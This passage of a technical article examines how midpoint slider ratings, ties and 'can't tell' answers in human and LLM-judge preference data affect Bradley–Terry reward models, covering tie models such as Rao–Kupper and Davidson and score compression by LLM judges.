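The inconsistency measures don't count midpoint answers, but Kirk and colleagues plotted a histogram of PRISM scores that does. It is smooth except for spikes at 1, 50 and 100. They attribute the spikes at 1 and 100 to people dragging the slider all the way to one end, and the spike at 50 to people not moving it.

This heap seems to have a different cause from the one in household surveys. PRISM participants never saw a number, so they are unlikely to have been rounding or thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty", and their scores don't bunch at other round numbers. The heap fits Mandel and Irwin's suspicion about sliders that start at 50, but PRISM had no comparison group whose slider started elsewhere.

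An unmoved slider doesn't show what the person thought, either. She may have had no opinion, skipped the question, or found the response middling and seen no reason to move the slider.

Some of the non-attitudes in the audit may come from sliders that participants never moved. Ghafouri and colleagues describe nine of their 44 PRISM cases, and four of those nine include a score of exactly 50. In one, a person rated the same polite reply to a thank-you 100 and 50. After the opening turn, PRISM participants rated two responses from the same model side by side, and two replies to a short pleasantry could easily have been identical. The person might have rated one copy 100 and left the other slider alone. This is an inference from PRISM's design, and the nine examples are not a random sample. Unmoved sliders also can't fully explain the greeting with three different scores, since a participant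 saw only two such responses at a time.

PluriHarms provides less evidence about whether middle ratings are uninformative. Li and colleagues describe its ratings as "heavily uni-modal", meaning that they have a single peak. A peak near the middle would be hard to interpret because so many of the prompts were deliberately borderline. They removed eight people who failed attention checks. One kind of check required a rating in a set range, such as 40 to 60, and a person who answered 50 to everything would have passed it.

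No published audit of preference data appears to have compared the number of exact 50s with the number of nearby scores, or counted how many of the 50s came from people without an opinion. Anyone could make the comparison with the public PRISM scores, but finding out what people meant by a 50 would require new data.

### Ties as sincere judgments

Ties are much better documented than midpoint ratings. Most of the figures come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better response or declare a tie. *TODO* (2024), a paper about using ties in training, reports that 29.4 percent of these votes were ties in one public dataset. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly 30 to 40 percent in three later datasets, which cover text, web search and images.

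A tie is the correct verdict when two models both answer an easy factual question correctly, so the share of tie votes should not be read as the share of people without an opinion. Tang and colleagues had a language model rate the questions behind 3,000 votes for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely when difficulty was rated 0, and 1.35 times as likely when subjectivity was rated 0.

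Voters also declare more ties when the models are related. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), ties made up 44 percent of votes on two versions of the same model, 43 percent on two sizes of the same model and 35 percent on unrelated models. When people did choose between two versions, they agreed with each other more than the models' overall scores would predict. Their votes were as one-sided as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a score gap 37 percent larger, or 21 percent larger when the analysis included ties. Voters seem to call a tie when the responses are alike and notice the difference when there is one. Ties chosen through inattention would not produce this pattern.

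The evidence conflicts on whether ties are more common between equally good models. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties were concentrated among pairs in which neither model beat the other by much. Tang and colleagues found almost no sign of this. The results may differ partly because Lee used the two models' head-to-head margin, while Tang and colleagues used the difference between their overall ratings. Two models can have the same overall rating because one is better at programming and the other at writing, and then voters will often have a clear favorite.

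A tie can be a sincere judgment of two responses and still be poor evidence that the models that wrote them are equally capable. Chatbot Arena's ranking methods treat a tie as a sign of equal ability and move the two models' ratings closer together. When Tang and colleagues ignored ties in these updates, their predictions of later votes, including ties, became 0.5 to 3 percent more accurate on average, depending on the rating method.

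None of these studies shows how many voters chose a tie because they couldn't judge the responses. Researchers could find out by offering "equally good" and "can't tell" as separate choices. A label such as "slightly better" is also ambiguous, since a rater can use it for a small difference or for a guess.

### Disagreement between raters

Another reply to the audit is that people's ratings may vary because their values do. Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of nearly identical prompts asking whether God exists, from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Nobody would expect those 14 people to want the same response, and people's ratings did differ within such clusters, even though the topic was the same.

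In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. These and other traits, including psychological ones, explained only 2.3 percent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 percent once Li and colleagues allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27 percent.

A person's earlier ratings predict her later ones better than her traits do. Li and colleagues showed the language model GPT-4.1 how a person had rated 100 prompts and had it predict her ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. Her history wouldn't help if her ratings were pure noise, but the improvement could come from a habit of using only the upper half of the scale rather than from her values.

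Differences between people can't explain why one person gives the same text two very different scores. Such inconsistent scores may still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who prefers one response in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference that developers could reasonably use. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

They recommend showing raters 5 to 8 percent of the items a second time, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that this would add about $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. Repeats would expose someone who rates a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next, but they would miss a rater who leaves the slider at 50 both times, because her ratings look consistent. To identify her, developers would need to record whether she moved the slider, or let her say that she has no opinion. PRISM participants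 could answer "not applicable" to detailed questions about a response, such as whether it was well written.

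## What empty answers do to a reward model

A rater who leaves every slider at 50 gives no information about which responses are better, but her ratings still go into training. What they do there depends on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the gap *d* between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* = score of A − score of B

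A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2.20 gives 90 percent. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about raters that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response has a true value, each rater sees that value with some bias, and she picks the response that looks better to her. The formula holds if the differences in bias follow a certain bell-shaped curve. A probability of 90 percent then means that nine in ten raters would choose response A. This account doesn't cover raters who have no opinion, because it assumes that every rater has one.

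Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which is the same as lowering the average of this loss (with natural logarithms):

loss = −log P(chosen response beats the other)

For a pair labeled 50/50, the loss counts each order by half:

loss = −½ log P(A beats B) − ½ log P(B beats A)

| Gap between A and B | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the label is 50/50 |
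|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.55 |

The loss for a choice of A falls as A's score rises further above B's, while the loss for a 50/50 label grows with any gap between the scores, so training on that label moves them together. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each label changes the scores. When A's score is 2 above B's, the slope is 0.38 for a 50/50 label and −0.12 for a choice of A, so one 50/50 label offsets about three choices of A.

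### How far the gap shrinks

Let *p* be the share of informed raters who prefer A, and let *e* be the share of answers that are empty. Empty answers split evenly between A and B on average, so the preference in the data is

observed preference = (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*/2

If *p* is 0.90 and *e* is 0.20, the observed preference is 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82. The gap that fits a preference *q* is log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), so the estimated gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52. (The 20 percent is only an illustration, since no audit has measured the real share.) Strong preferences lose the most:

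| Informed raters who prefer A | Observed preference | True gap | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

If a fifth of the answers are empty, the observed preference for A would be only 90 percent even if every informed rater chose A, so no estimated gap can exceed 2.20.

Many datasets don't let raters mark a tie, so a rater with no preference has to choose one response. If she chooses at random, half her votes go to each side, which has the same average effect as answering 50/50. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that any reward model has the same expected loss under two labeling schemes with the same average label.

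With a limited number of labels, though, coin flips are worse because they add noise. Suppose informed raters are nearly evenly split and half of 100 labels are empty. If the empty labels are all 50/50, the 100 labels carry about as much information as 50 informative ones. If the empty labels are coin flips, the signal is just as weak but the noise is twice as large, so the 100 labels carry only about as much information as 25 informative ones. Liu, Pan and colleagues show that finer labels have this kind of advantage in general.

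Their results depend on the assumption that raters' labels average out to the share of the whole population who would prefer A. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's report that 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. The average is accurate when errors cancel. If a fifth of those people had written down 1,000 pounds because they had no idea, the average would have been about 1,158. Empty answers break the assumption in the same way, moving the average label from 0.90 to 0.82.

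A developer who knows *e* can correct for the empty answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They fitted the reward model as if each answer had a 10 percent chance of being random, which is the mixture above with *e* at 0.10. Their reason was that people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. The correction recovers the true gap only if the share of random answers is about 10 percent for every kind of question.

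### When the ranking changes

Shrunken gaps may not matter much. A reward model is meant to pick out better responses, and Sun and colleagues argue that it only needs to rank responses correctly to do this. For any single pair, empty answers can't reverse the ranking, because the observed preference is above one half whenever *p* is.

The size of the gap still affects how far training goes. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model moves away from its original behavior. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) sets out the standard solution, in which training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by exp(*d*/β), where *d* is the gap and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, a gap of 2.20 multiplies the odds by 9, and a gap of 1.52 multiplies them by 4.6. A developer can compensate with a weaker penalty, but no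 single adjustment fits every pair, because large gaps shrink by a bigger proportion than small ones.

Empty answers do more harm when some responses attract more of them than others. Suppose one response deserves an 80 on a 100-point scale, but it is about a technical subject and half of its raters leave the slider at 50. Its average is 65. Another response deserves a 70, and all of its raters understood it, so it averages 70 and ranks first. The order flips when more than a third of the first response's ratings are left at 50. If half of the ratings were left at 50 for both responses, the responses would average 65 and 60, and the better one would stay ahead.

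Comparisons avoid this error when both responses answer the same prompt and the same person judges them. But Sun and colleagues point out that each response typically appears in only one comparison, so a reward model must generalize from features that responses share. In a made-up example, raters compare responses to medical questions. When two responses differ only in accuracy, 90 percent of informed raters prefer the accurate one, but half of all judgments are empty. When they differ only in friendliness, every rater has a view and 80 percent prefer the friendly one.

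| Feature | True gap | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| Friendliness | 1.39 | 1.39 |

If the scores are additive, informed raters would choose an accurate but dry answer over a friendly but wrong one 69 percent of the time. The reward model predicts 37 percent, so it steers training toward the friendly answer, and this can happen even if no rater prefers wrong answers.

The empty labels favor neither response, so they don't train a language model to answer "50 percent" or to write cautiously. If raters mark down cautious wording, that is a separate influence.

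### Five ways to handle a tie

When raters can declare ties, the developer's simplest option is to drop them. Meta's Llama team collected four levels of preference for Llama 3 but kept only "significantly better" and "better", according to Liu, Pan and colleagues. A second option is to pick a winner by coin flip. A third is to give the tie a soft label of 0.5, which has the same average effect as the coin flip but with less noise.

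The other two options add a third outcome to the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning behind both. In 1967, Rao and Kupper proposed that a judge declares a tie when the difference she perceives is below some threshold α:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(α − *d*))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(α + *d*))

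P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Davidson objected in 1970 that this changes the odds of A against B among people who do choose. His model keeps those odds at exp(*d*) and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

P(A wins) = exp(*d*/2) / *S*

P(B wins) = exp(−*d*/2) / *S*

P(tie) = 2ν / *S*

Here *S* = exp(*d*/2) + exp(−*d*/2) + 2ν, and ν sets how common ties are. With α at log 3 and ν at 1, the values that Chen and colleagues use, two equally good responses tie half of the time in both models. For a gap of 2.20, the models differ:

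| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 90% | not possible | 10% |
| Rao–Kupper | 75% | 21% | 4% |
| Davidson | 56% | 38% | 6% |

Whether to drop ties or label them 0.5 depends on where they come from. The next table gives the gap an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would estimate in each case when the true gap is 2.20.

| Source of the ties | Ties dropped | Ties labeled 0.5 or decided by coin flip |
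|---|---|---|
| A fifth of answers are empty | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| Rao–Kupper judges | 3.04 | 1.79 |
| Davidson judges | 2.20 | 1.10 |

Dropping ties gives exactly the right gap if the ties carry no information, but it exaggerates the gap if judges behave as Rao and Kupper assumed. Soft labels shrink the gap in all three cases.

Liu, Ge and Zhu derive the Rao–Kupper shrinkage in general and show that it has a limit. With α at log 3, the estimated gap is at most 0.51 below the true one, because sincere ties become rare when one response is much better. Empty answers don't become rarer, so the shrinkage they cause keeps growing with the true gap. If sincere ties and empty answers are equally common overall, empty answers therefore shrink the estimated gap more where the preference is clearest.

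How people handle ties also matters when they use votes to compare whole models. Lee recalculated winning margins on Chatbot Arena by dropping ties, by counting each tie as half a vote for each side, and by counting every tie against the same model. Including ties lowered the smallest margins, so Lee calls results without ties a best case.

### Training with ties

The experiments with ties mostly test whether a tie model handles near-equal responses better than the ordinary model does. Hardly any of them involve raters who didn't know which response was better.

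Chen and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much training has raised the model's probability of writing it. The researchers identified ties automatically, without people declaring any. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries of online posts, they used a model trained on all the pairs and treated the ones it could barely separate as ties.

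Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring version treated as the winner, made the translations and summaries worse. Adding the same pairs with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model did not cause this harm, and the language model stayed closer to its original behavior at about the same quality. The score gaps on new Chinese-to-English translations, with the weakest of three penalties, help explain why.

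| Training | Average gap, clear pairs | Average gap, tied pairs | Spread of gaps, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, no ties | 8.2 | 0.7 | 13.2 |
| Ordinary DPO, with ties | 2.4 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, with ties | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Davidson, with ties | 4.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

(The spread is the standard deviation.) The model trained without ties had strong preferences between nearly identical translations, and they were about as likely to go one way as the other. Dropping sincere ties therefore keeps a model from learning that some differences don't matter. The tie models were right to learn this, since the pairs really were close in quality. If the ties had come from raters who couldn't read Chinese, the tie models would have learned to ignore real differences just as readily.

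Liu, Ge and Zhu used two language models, Llama and Qwen, to find ties in HH-RLHF, a set of more than 160,000 human comparisons that Anthropic published. Llama labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen labeled 3,553, so the count depended heavily on which model did the labeling. Because ties were so rare, Liu, Ge and Zhu trained on smaller samples with different shares of ties. The language model trained with a tie model beat the one trained the ordinary way more often as the share of ties rose, and most clearly when every pair was a tie. That last comparison is very easy to win, because the ordinary method then learns only from pairs in which Llama or Qwen rated the winner no better than the loser.

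Liu, Ge and Zhu also tried correcting for sincere ties in data that has none, by subtracting the predicted shrinkage during training. With a small language model, accuracy on test pairs rose from 53.3 to 60.4 percent at the best of three settings. All four accuracies they report are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test set of only about 240 pairs. With a set that small, a gain of seven points could be partly luck. With a larger model, the corrected version won 56 percent of decided comparisons when Llama was the judge and 54 percent when Qwen was. They name the lack of human-labeled ties as their main limitation.

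In the third of these 2024 papers, Liu, Pan and colleagues compared labels with two, three and five levels, and also gave one reward model the exact probability that A is better. Finer labels led to more accurate reward models. For a fixed number of samples, including a certain share of ties also helped. Human raters can't supply exact probabilities, so at least those labels were simulated, and they fit the theory's assumption that labels are right on average.

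Tang and colleagues (2025) studied real human votes from Chatbot Arena and predicted them better when they ignored ties. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen votes changed almost nothing, so the improvement didn't come just from making fewer updates. But they were ranking chatbots, not training a reward model, so their result doesn't show that reward models should drop ties.

#### Results from 2026

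*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with human labels. It uses HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, in which raters compare two responses on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. The method extends the Rao–Kupper idea to all seven levels. It divides the possible score gaps into seven intervals, one for each level, and learns the boundaries in training rather than having the developer set them. The paper compares this method with three common adjustments to the Bradley–Terry loss: requiring a larger gap for stronger preferences, giving stronger preferences more weight, and using soft labels.

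With one Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, Afsharrad and colleagues' best version scored 84.3 percent on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better response first. The three adjustments scored 80.2, 75.7 and 72.2 percent. But across three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks, Afsharrad and colleagues' version had the highest average in only seven of twelve comparisons. The evidence that it uses graded preferences well is good, but less consistent than they suggest. They also report that when it ranks a pair wrongly, the average gap between the two scores is 0.50, against 3.83 for the ordinary model. That comparison is less convincing, because their method shrinks all gaps, including those in pairs it ranks correctly.

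A zero on the rating scale means the rater finds the responses about equal or is unsure which is better. A rater who can't judge the responses therefore teaches the reward model to give them similar scores.

They also replaced some of the HelpSteer2 labels with random ones, which is the closest anyone in this group came to testing empty answers.

| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench | Safety questions | Reasoning questions |
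|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 89.7% | 80.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 88.5% | 72.2% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 87.8% | 61.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 74.3% | 72.4% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 48.0% | 66.8% |

With half of the labels random, the reward model still ranked three in four pairs correctly, as one would expect if evenly spread empty answers shrink gaps without reversing them. At that level, reasoning scores fell far more than safety scores, though the noise was the same for both. The reasoning scores vary too much to say how large the difference is. Models trained with a milder kind of noise varied by almost four points with no clear pattern, so the drop at 25 percent could also be chance. None of these experiments tested labels stuck at zero, which may not have the same effect as random labels.

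Dropping ties worked about as well as labeling them 0.5 in *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict what will happen next in three small puzzle games. A program compared two predictions and declared a tie when both were equally far from the truth. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, the main method's error was 0.078 without ties and 0.085 with them, well within the margin of error, and the other games showed no consistent pattern. The tied predictions really were equally accurate, so the result is not evidence about ties that a rater declares out of ignorance.

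Developers of video generators also use tie models. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that the ordinary Bradley–Terry model often leaves large score gaps between tied videos, and uses a tie model to keep those gaps near zero. This is an improvement if the raters found the videos equally good, but if they were unsure, some of the large gaps might have been right.

Another approach is to represent uncertainty in the reward model's output. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the model gives each response a probability for every rating on a scale instead of a single score. A wide distribution can indicate that a case is ambiguous or that raters disagree about it, but it isn't a reliable sign of empty answers. An optional step in the method uses the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" to assign responses to parts of the scale. If raters choose "normal" whenever they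 have no idea, the model will learn to assign those responses a high probability of being mediocre.

### Telling "equally good" from "I don't know"

In both tie models, the chance of a tie depends only on the score gap and a constant, so a tie from a careful rater affects training in the same way as a tie from a confused one. A better formula can't separate the two, because the data don't record the difference.

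A developer could try to estimate the share of empty ties by adding it to the Rao–Kupper model:

P(tie) = *e* + (1 − *e*) × P(tie in the Rao–Kupper model)

If the model of sincere ties is right, such ties should almost disappear when one response is far better, and any ties left would be empty. On Chatbot Arena, Tang and colleagues found that ties were only 4 to 11 percent less likely than usual when the two models' ratings were furthest apart. Under the formula, most of those ties would probably count as empty, although many may have been correct verdicts on easy questions. Even a good estimate of *e* wouldn't identify which ties to remove.

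The more direct remedy is to ask raters whether they mean a tie or can't tell, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017 with separate buttons for "tie" and "can't tell". For a task in which a robot balances a pendulum, they told raters to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen in both clips, and many "can't tells" where it was out of sight. They labeled ties 0.5 and left the "can't tell" answers out of training. Later datasets that merge the two answers lose this distinction.

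A second button won't catch every empty answer. For the Atari games, the instructions asked people to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused, and in the Health and Retirement Study many people who were unsure said 50 even though they could have said "don't know". People who guess a winner never see a question about ties. To find them, developers would have to ask raters, after every comparison or at least a random sample, whether they had a reason for their choice or were guessing.

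Leaving out the "can't tell" answers also leaves less data on the subjects that raters find hardest. In the medical example, dropping the empty half would restore the gap for accuracy to 2.20, but the estimate would be based on half as many answers. If almost nobody can judge a subject, the reward model's scores for it will depend on what it learned from other data, and the developer would do better to send those pairs to someone who knows the subject.

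## Language models as raters

Many developers now use language models instead of people to rate responses because it is faster and cheaper. An LLM judge could have learned to avoid the ends of a scale from the human writing and ratings in its training data, even though it doesn't get bored or leave a slider untouched. The clearest evidence that some LLM judges do this comes from medicine.

### Clock drawings scored from 0 to 5

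Clinicians sometimes screen older people for cognitive impairment by asking them to draw a clock showing ten past eleven. A trained rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet as raters on 597 such drawings from a large American study of aging. The sample included about 100 drawings for each human score, so that both ends of the scale had plenty of cases. The models received a short description of each score but no examples.

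GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by 0.67 points on average and were within one point of them 92 percent of the time. But GPT-5 avoided the ends of the scale. Of the 97 drawings that people scored 0, it scored 57 as 1 and only 34 as 0. Of the 100 that people scored 5, it scored 60 as 4 and only 22 as 5. Gemini gave a 5 to only three of those 100.

Errors at the ends of a scale can only go inward, so any imperfect rater would show some of this pattern. The human scores also contain mistakes, and a drawing that got a 5 by mistake should get a lower score from the next rater. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained an image model on other drawings from the same study. It erred toward the middle on 25.6 percent of the drawings, compared with 34.0 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5's average scores also rose slightly less steeply with the human scores than the trained model's did, a difference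 of about a quarter of a point between 0 and 5. GPT-5 seems to compress its scores, but by less than the raw counts suggest.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two changes to GPT-5's prompt. One added 30 scored drawings, five for each level. The other removed the medical wording, in case it was making the model cautious, and described the task as judging the quality of an image.

| Prompt | Average error | Human 0s that got a 0 | Human 5s that got a 5 |
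|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical wording | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped a lot at the top of the scale and only a little at the bottom. Removing the medical wording made results at the top much worse, so caution about medical verdicts is probably not the cause of the compression. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the compression is intrinsic to the models and not a product of the prompt. But GPT-5 recognized between 5 and 52 percent of the best drawings depending on the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

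They also argue that GPT-5 could recognize a 5 but was reluctant to give one, because it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that people scored 4. But a reluctant rater would still give more 5s to the better drawings, and GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that people scored 5. This suggests that it couldn't tell what separated a 4 from a 5 for the human raters. Reluctance better explains its ratings at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 0 to only two of the drawings that people scored 1, so it could tell the two levels apart but needed a much worse drawing before it would give a 0.

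The harm from this compression depends on how the scores are used. Zhang and colleagues count a score of 3 or lower as a sign of impairment, so scoring a 0 as 1 or a 5 as 4 does not change anyone's screening result. Scoring a 4 or 5 as 3 or lower does change it. GPT-5 did this for 19 percent of the drawings that people scored 4 or 5, compared with 55 percent for GPT-5.4, 69 percent for Claude and 72 percent for Gemini. It is unclear whether the other three models compress their scores more than GPT-5 or are stricter.

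### Favorite scores

A judge can also overuse a score that isn't in the middle. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models rate almost 4,800 responses that people had also rated from 1 to 5. Mistral-Small gave more 4s than the human raters did, and GPT-4o also favored 4s. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the responses a 5. These scores are above the scale's midpoint of 3, although Zhang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that judges compress their scores toward the center.

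The table shows what happens when a judge moves each score halfway toward the middle of the scale, or halfway toward a favorite score of 4.

| Deserved score | Moved toward 3 | Moved toward 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Central tendency bias pulls a judge's scores toward the middle score of 3. It raises low scores and lowers high ones, so it can leave the average unchanged. A judge that favors 4 instead raises scores below 4, which makes mediocre responses look good. A developer who compares only the judge's average with the human average will notice the preference for 4 but may miss the pull toward 3.

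The judges' favorite scores don't seem to depend on the digits. Li and colleagues replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals, and also changed the order in which the prompt described the levels. Many individual scores changed. When the descriptions ran from 5 down to 1, GPT-4o changed 24 percent of its scores on one set of responses, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B changed 46 percent. But the overall distribution of scores stayed much the same for every judge except Qwen3-8B.

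Small models that judge search results also err mostly in one direction. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), four of them rated how relevant passages were to a search, from 0 to 3. They scored 45 to 67 percent of the passages higher than people did and only 5 to 12 percent lower. They rarely gave an irrelevant passage a 3 but often gave it a 1 or a 2. This looks like compression at the bottom of the scale. A pull toward the middle should also lower the scores of the best passages, but the overall percentages are a poor test of that because a passage that deserves a 0 cannot be scored any lower.

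Other information in the prompt can move scores too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) added a note telling models that a text was a revision and that an earlier version had received a certain score. The score was made up and always below 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Seven of eight models scored texts lower with the note than without it, by 0.03 to 0.71 points on average. The texts were good enough to earn between 3 and 5, so an analyst who didn't know about the note could easily mistake the drop for a pull toward the middle.

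### Reading the score from the probabilities

Before a language model judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could write. Developers usually use only the most likely score, but they can instead average all the possible scores, weighting each by its probability.

| Score | Probability for response A | Probability for response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
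| 3 | 15% | 30% |
| 4 | 60% | 45% |
| 5 | 20% | 5% |
| **Most likely score** | **4** | **4** |
| **Average score** | **3.95** | **3.30** |

The average for B is 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.30. Both responses have a most likely score of 4, but A's higher average shows that the judge leans toward A.

Averaging can pull scores toward the middle of the scale, which matters to anyone who uses the score itself and not just the ranking. The average reaches 5 only if the judge puts all of its probability on 5. A response also gets a 3 whether the judge confidently rates it as mediocre or puts 20 percent on every score. An even spread is the closest equivalent to "I don't know" on such a scale, and a developer can see it only by looking at all the probabilities.

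Averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, usually ranks responses better than taking the most likely score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods with four judges on pairs in which one response was known to be better. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. In one test, taking the most likely score on a scale from 1 to 9 produced ties on 17 percent of the pairs with GPT-4o and 35 percent with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, averaging picked the better response 72 and 69 percent of the time, respectively, so the probabilities often contained a preference missing from the written score.

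A longer scale doesn't reliably remove the ties. With 99 points instead of nine, Llama tied 24 percent of the pairs and GPT-4o still tied 20 percent. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tried five scales, from three points to 100, with small judge models on several datasets. Averaging the possible scores beat taking the most likely one in most cases, but each scale was best at least once.

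Asking the judge to reason in writing first can also remove useful information. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, reasoning reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities from about 10 percent of the scale to about 4 percent, because the score was largely fixed by the time the reasoning ended. Leaving out the reasoning raised the accuracy of separate ratings by 6.5 points when they averaged the scores by probability and by 1.4 points when they used the most likely score.

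How a score is read from a model also affects how often its scores conflict with its direct comparisons. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that five-point scores from Llama-3.1-70B conflicted with the same model's direct comparisons in 23.3 percent of pairs. Averaging over a finer scale cut this to 14.9 percent. The conflicts include pairs where two responses got equal scores but the model chose one of them in a direct comparison, so part of the improvement probably comes from having fewer equal scores.

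### Ties between separate ratings

People give equal ratings too. *BayesJudge* (2026) compares eight people's ratings of pairs of summaries and reports ties in 14.7 percent of cases, with little difference between experts and online workers.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 rated several responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, much as survey respondents round their answers. It gave two responses to the same prompt equal scores about two-thirds of the time, compared with 16 percent for the reference scores that came with the data.

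To see whether GPT-5 could tell the responses apart, Landesberg had it compare 7,000 pairs directly, with a tie as one of the options.

| Method | Ties | Correct when it chose a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 59.8% | 75.2% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% |

In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 had given both responses the same rating although their reference scores differed. When it compared those responses directly, it chose the better one 78.5 percent of the time, and 94 percent of the time when the reference scores were far apart. Most of these ties therefore arose because its separate ratings were too coarse, not because it couldn't tell which response was better.

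Direct comparison isn't always the best method. Landesberg found that its benefit was less dependable when the task was to pick the best of four responses. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, GPT-4o did better with direct comparisons, but smaller models often did better with separate ratings.

#### Ties that come from the instructions

The prompt can also lead a judge to declare ties. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied prompts that tell judges not to be impressed by citations. In 100 of their pairs of answers, both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but one explained it fully while the other skipped or weakened a step and displayed its sources more prominently. Two people independently preferred the full explanation in 91 of these pairs.

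With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the full explanation almost every time. With a stricter prompt that put correctness first, Claude declared ties on 42 percent of the pairs and DeepSeek V4-Flash on 33 percent, compared with 9 percent for the human raters. Claude had distinguished the answers under the plain prompt, so an inability to tell them apart can't explain its ties. Declaring a tie may have been a reasonable way to follow the instructions, because both answers were correct.

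Zhao and colleagues also tested 100 pairs whose two items people found very hard to tell apart. The human raters declared ties on 96 percent of these pairs, and the model judges on 96 to 100 percent under the stricter prompts. So the same prompt can produce ties that match human judgment on one set of pairs but hide real differences in another.

### Ignorance or a scale habit

If a middle score means "I don't know", it should appear mainly on cases that the judge can't assess. If the judge is just in the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, middle scores should also appear on easy cases. No published study seems to have tested this directly for middle scores, but some results are relevant.

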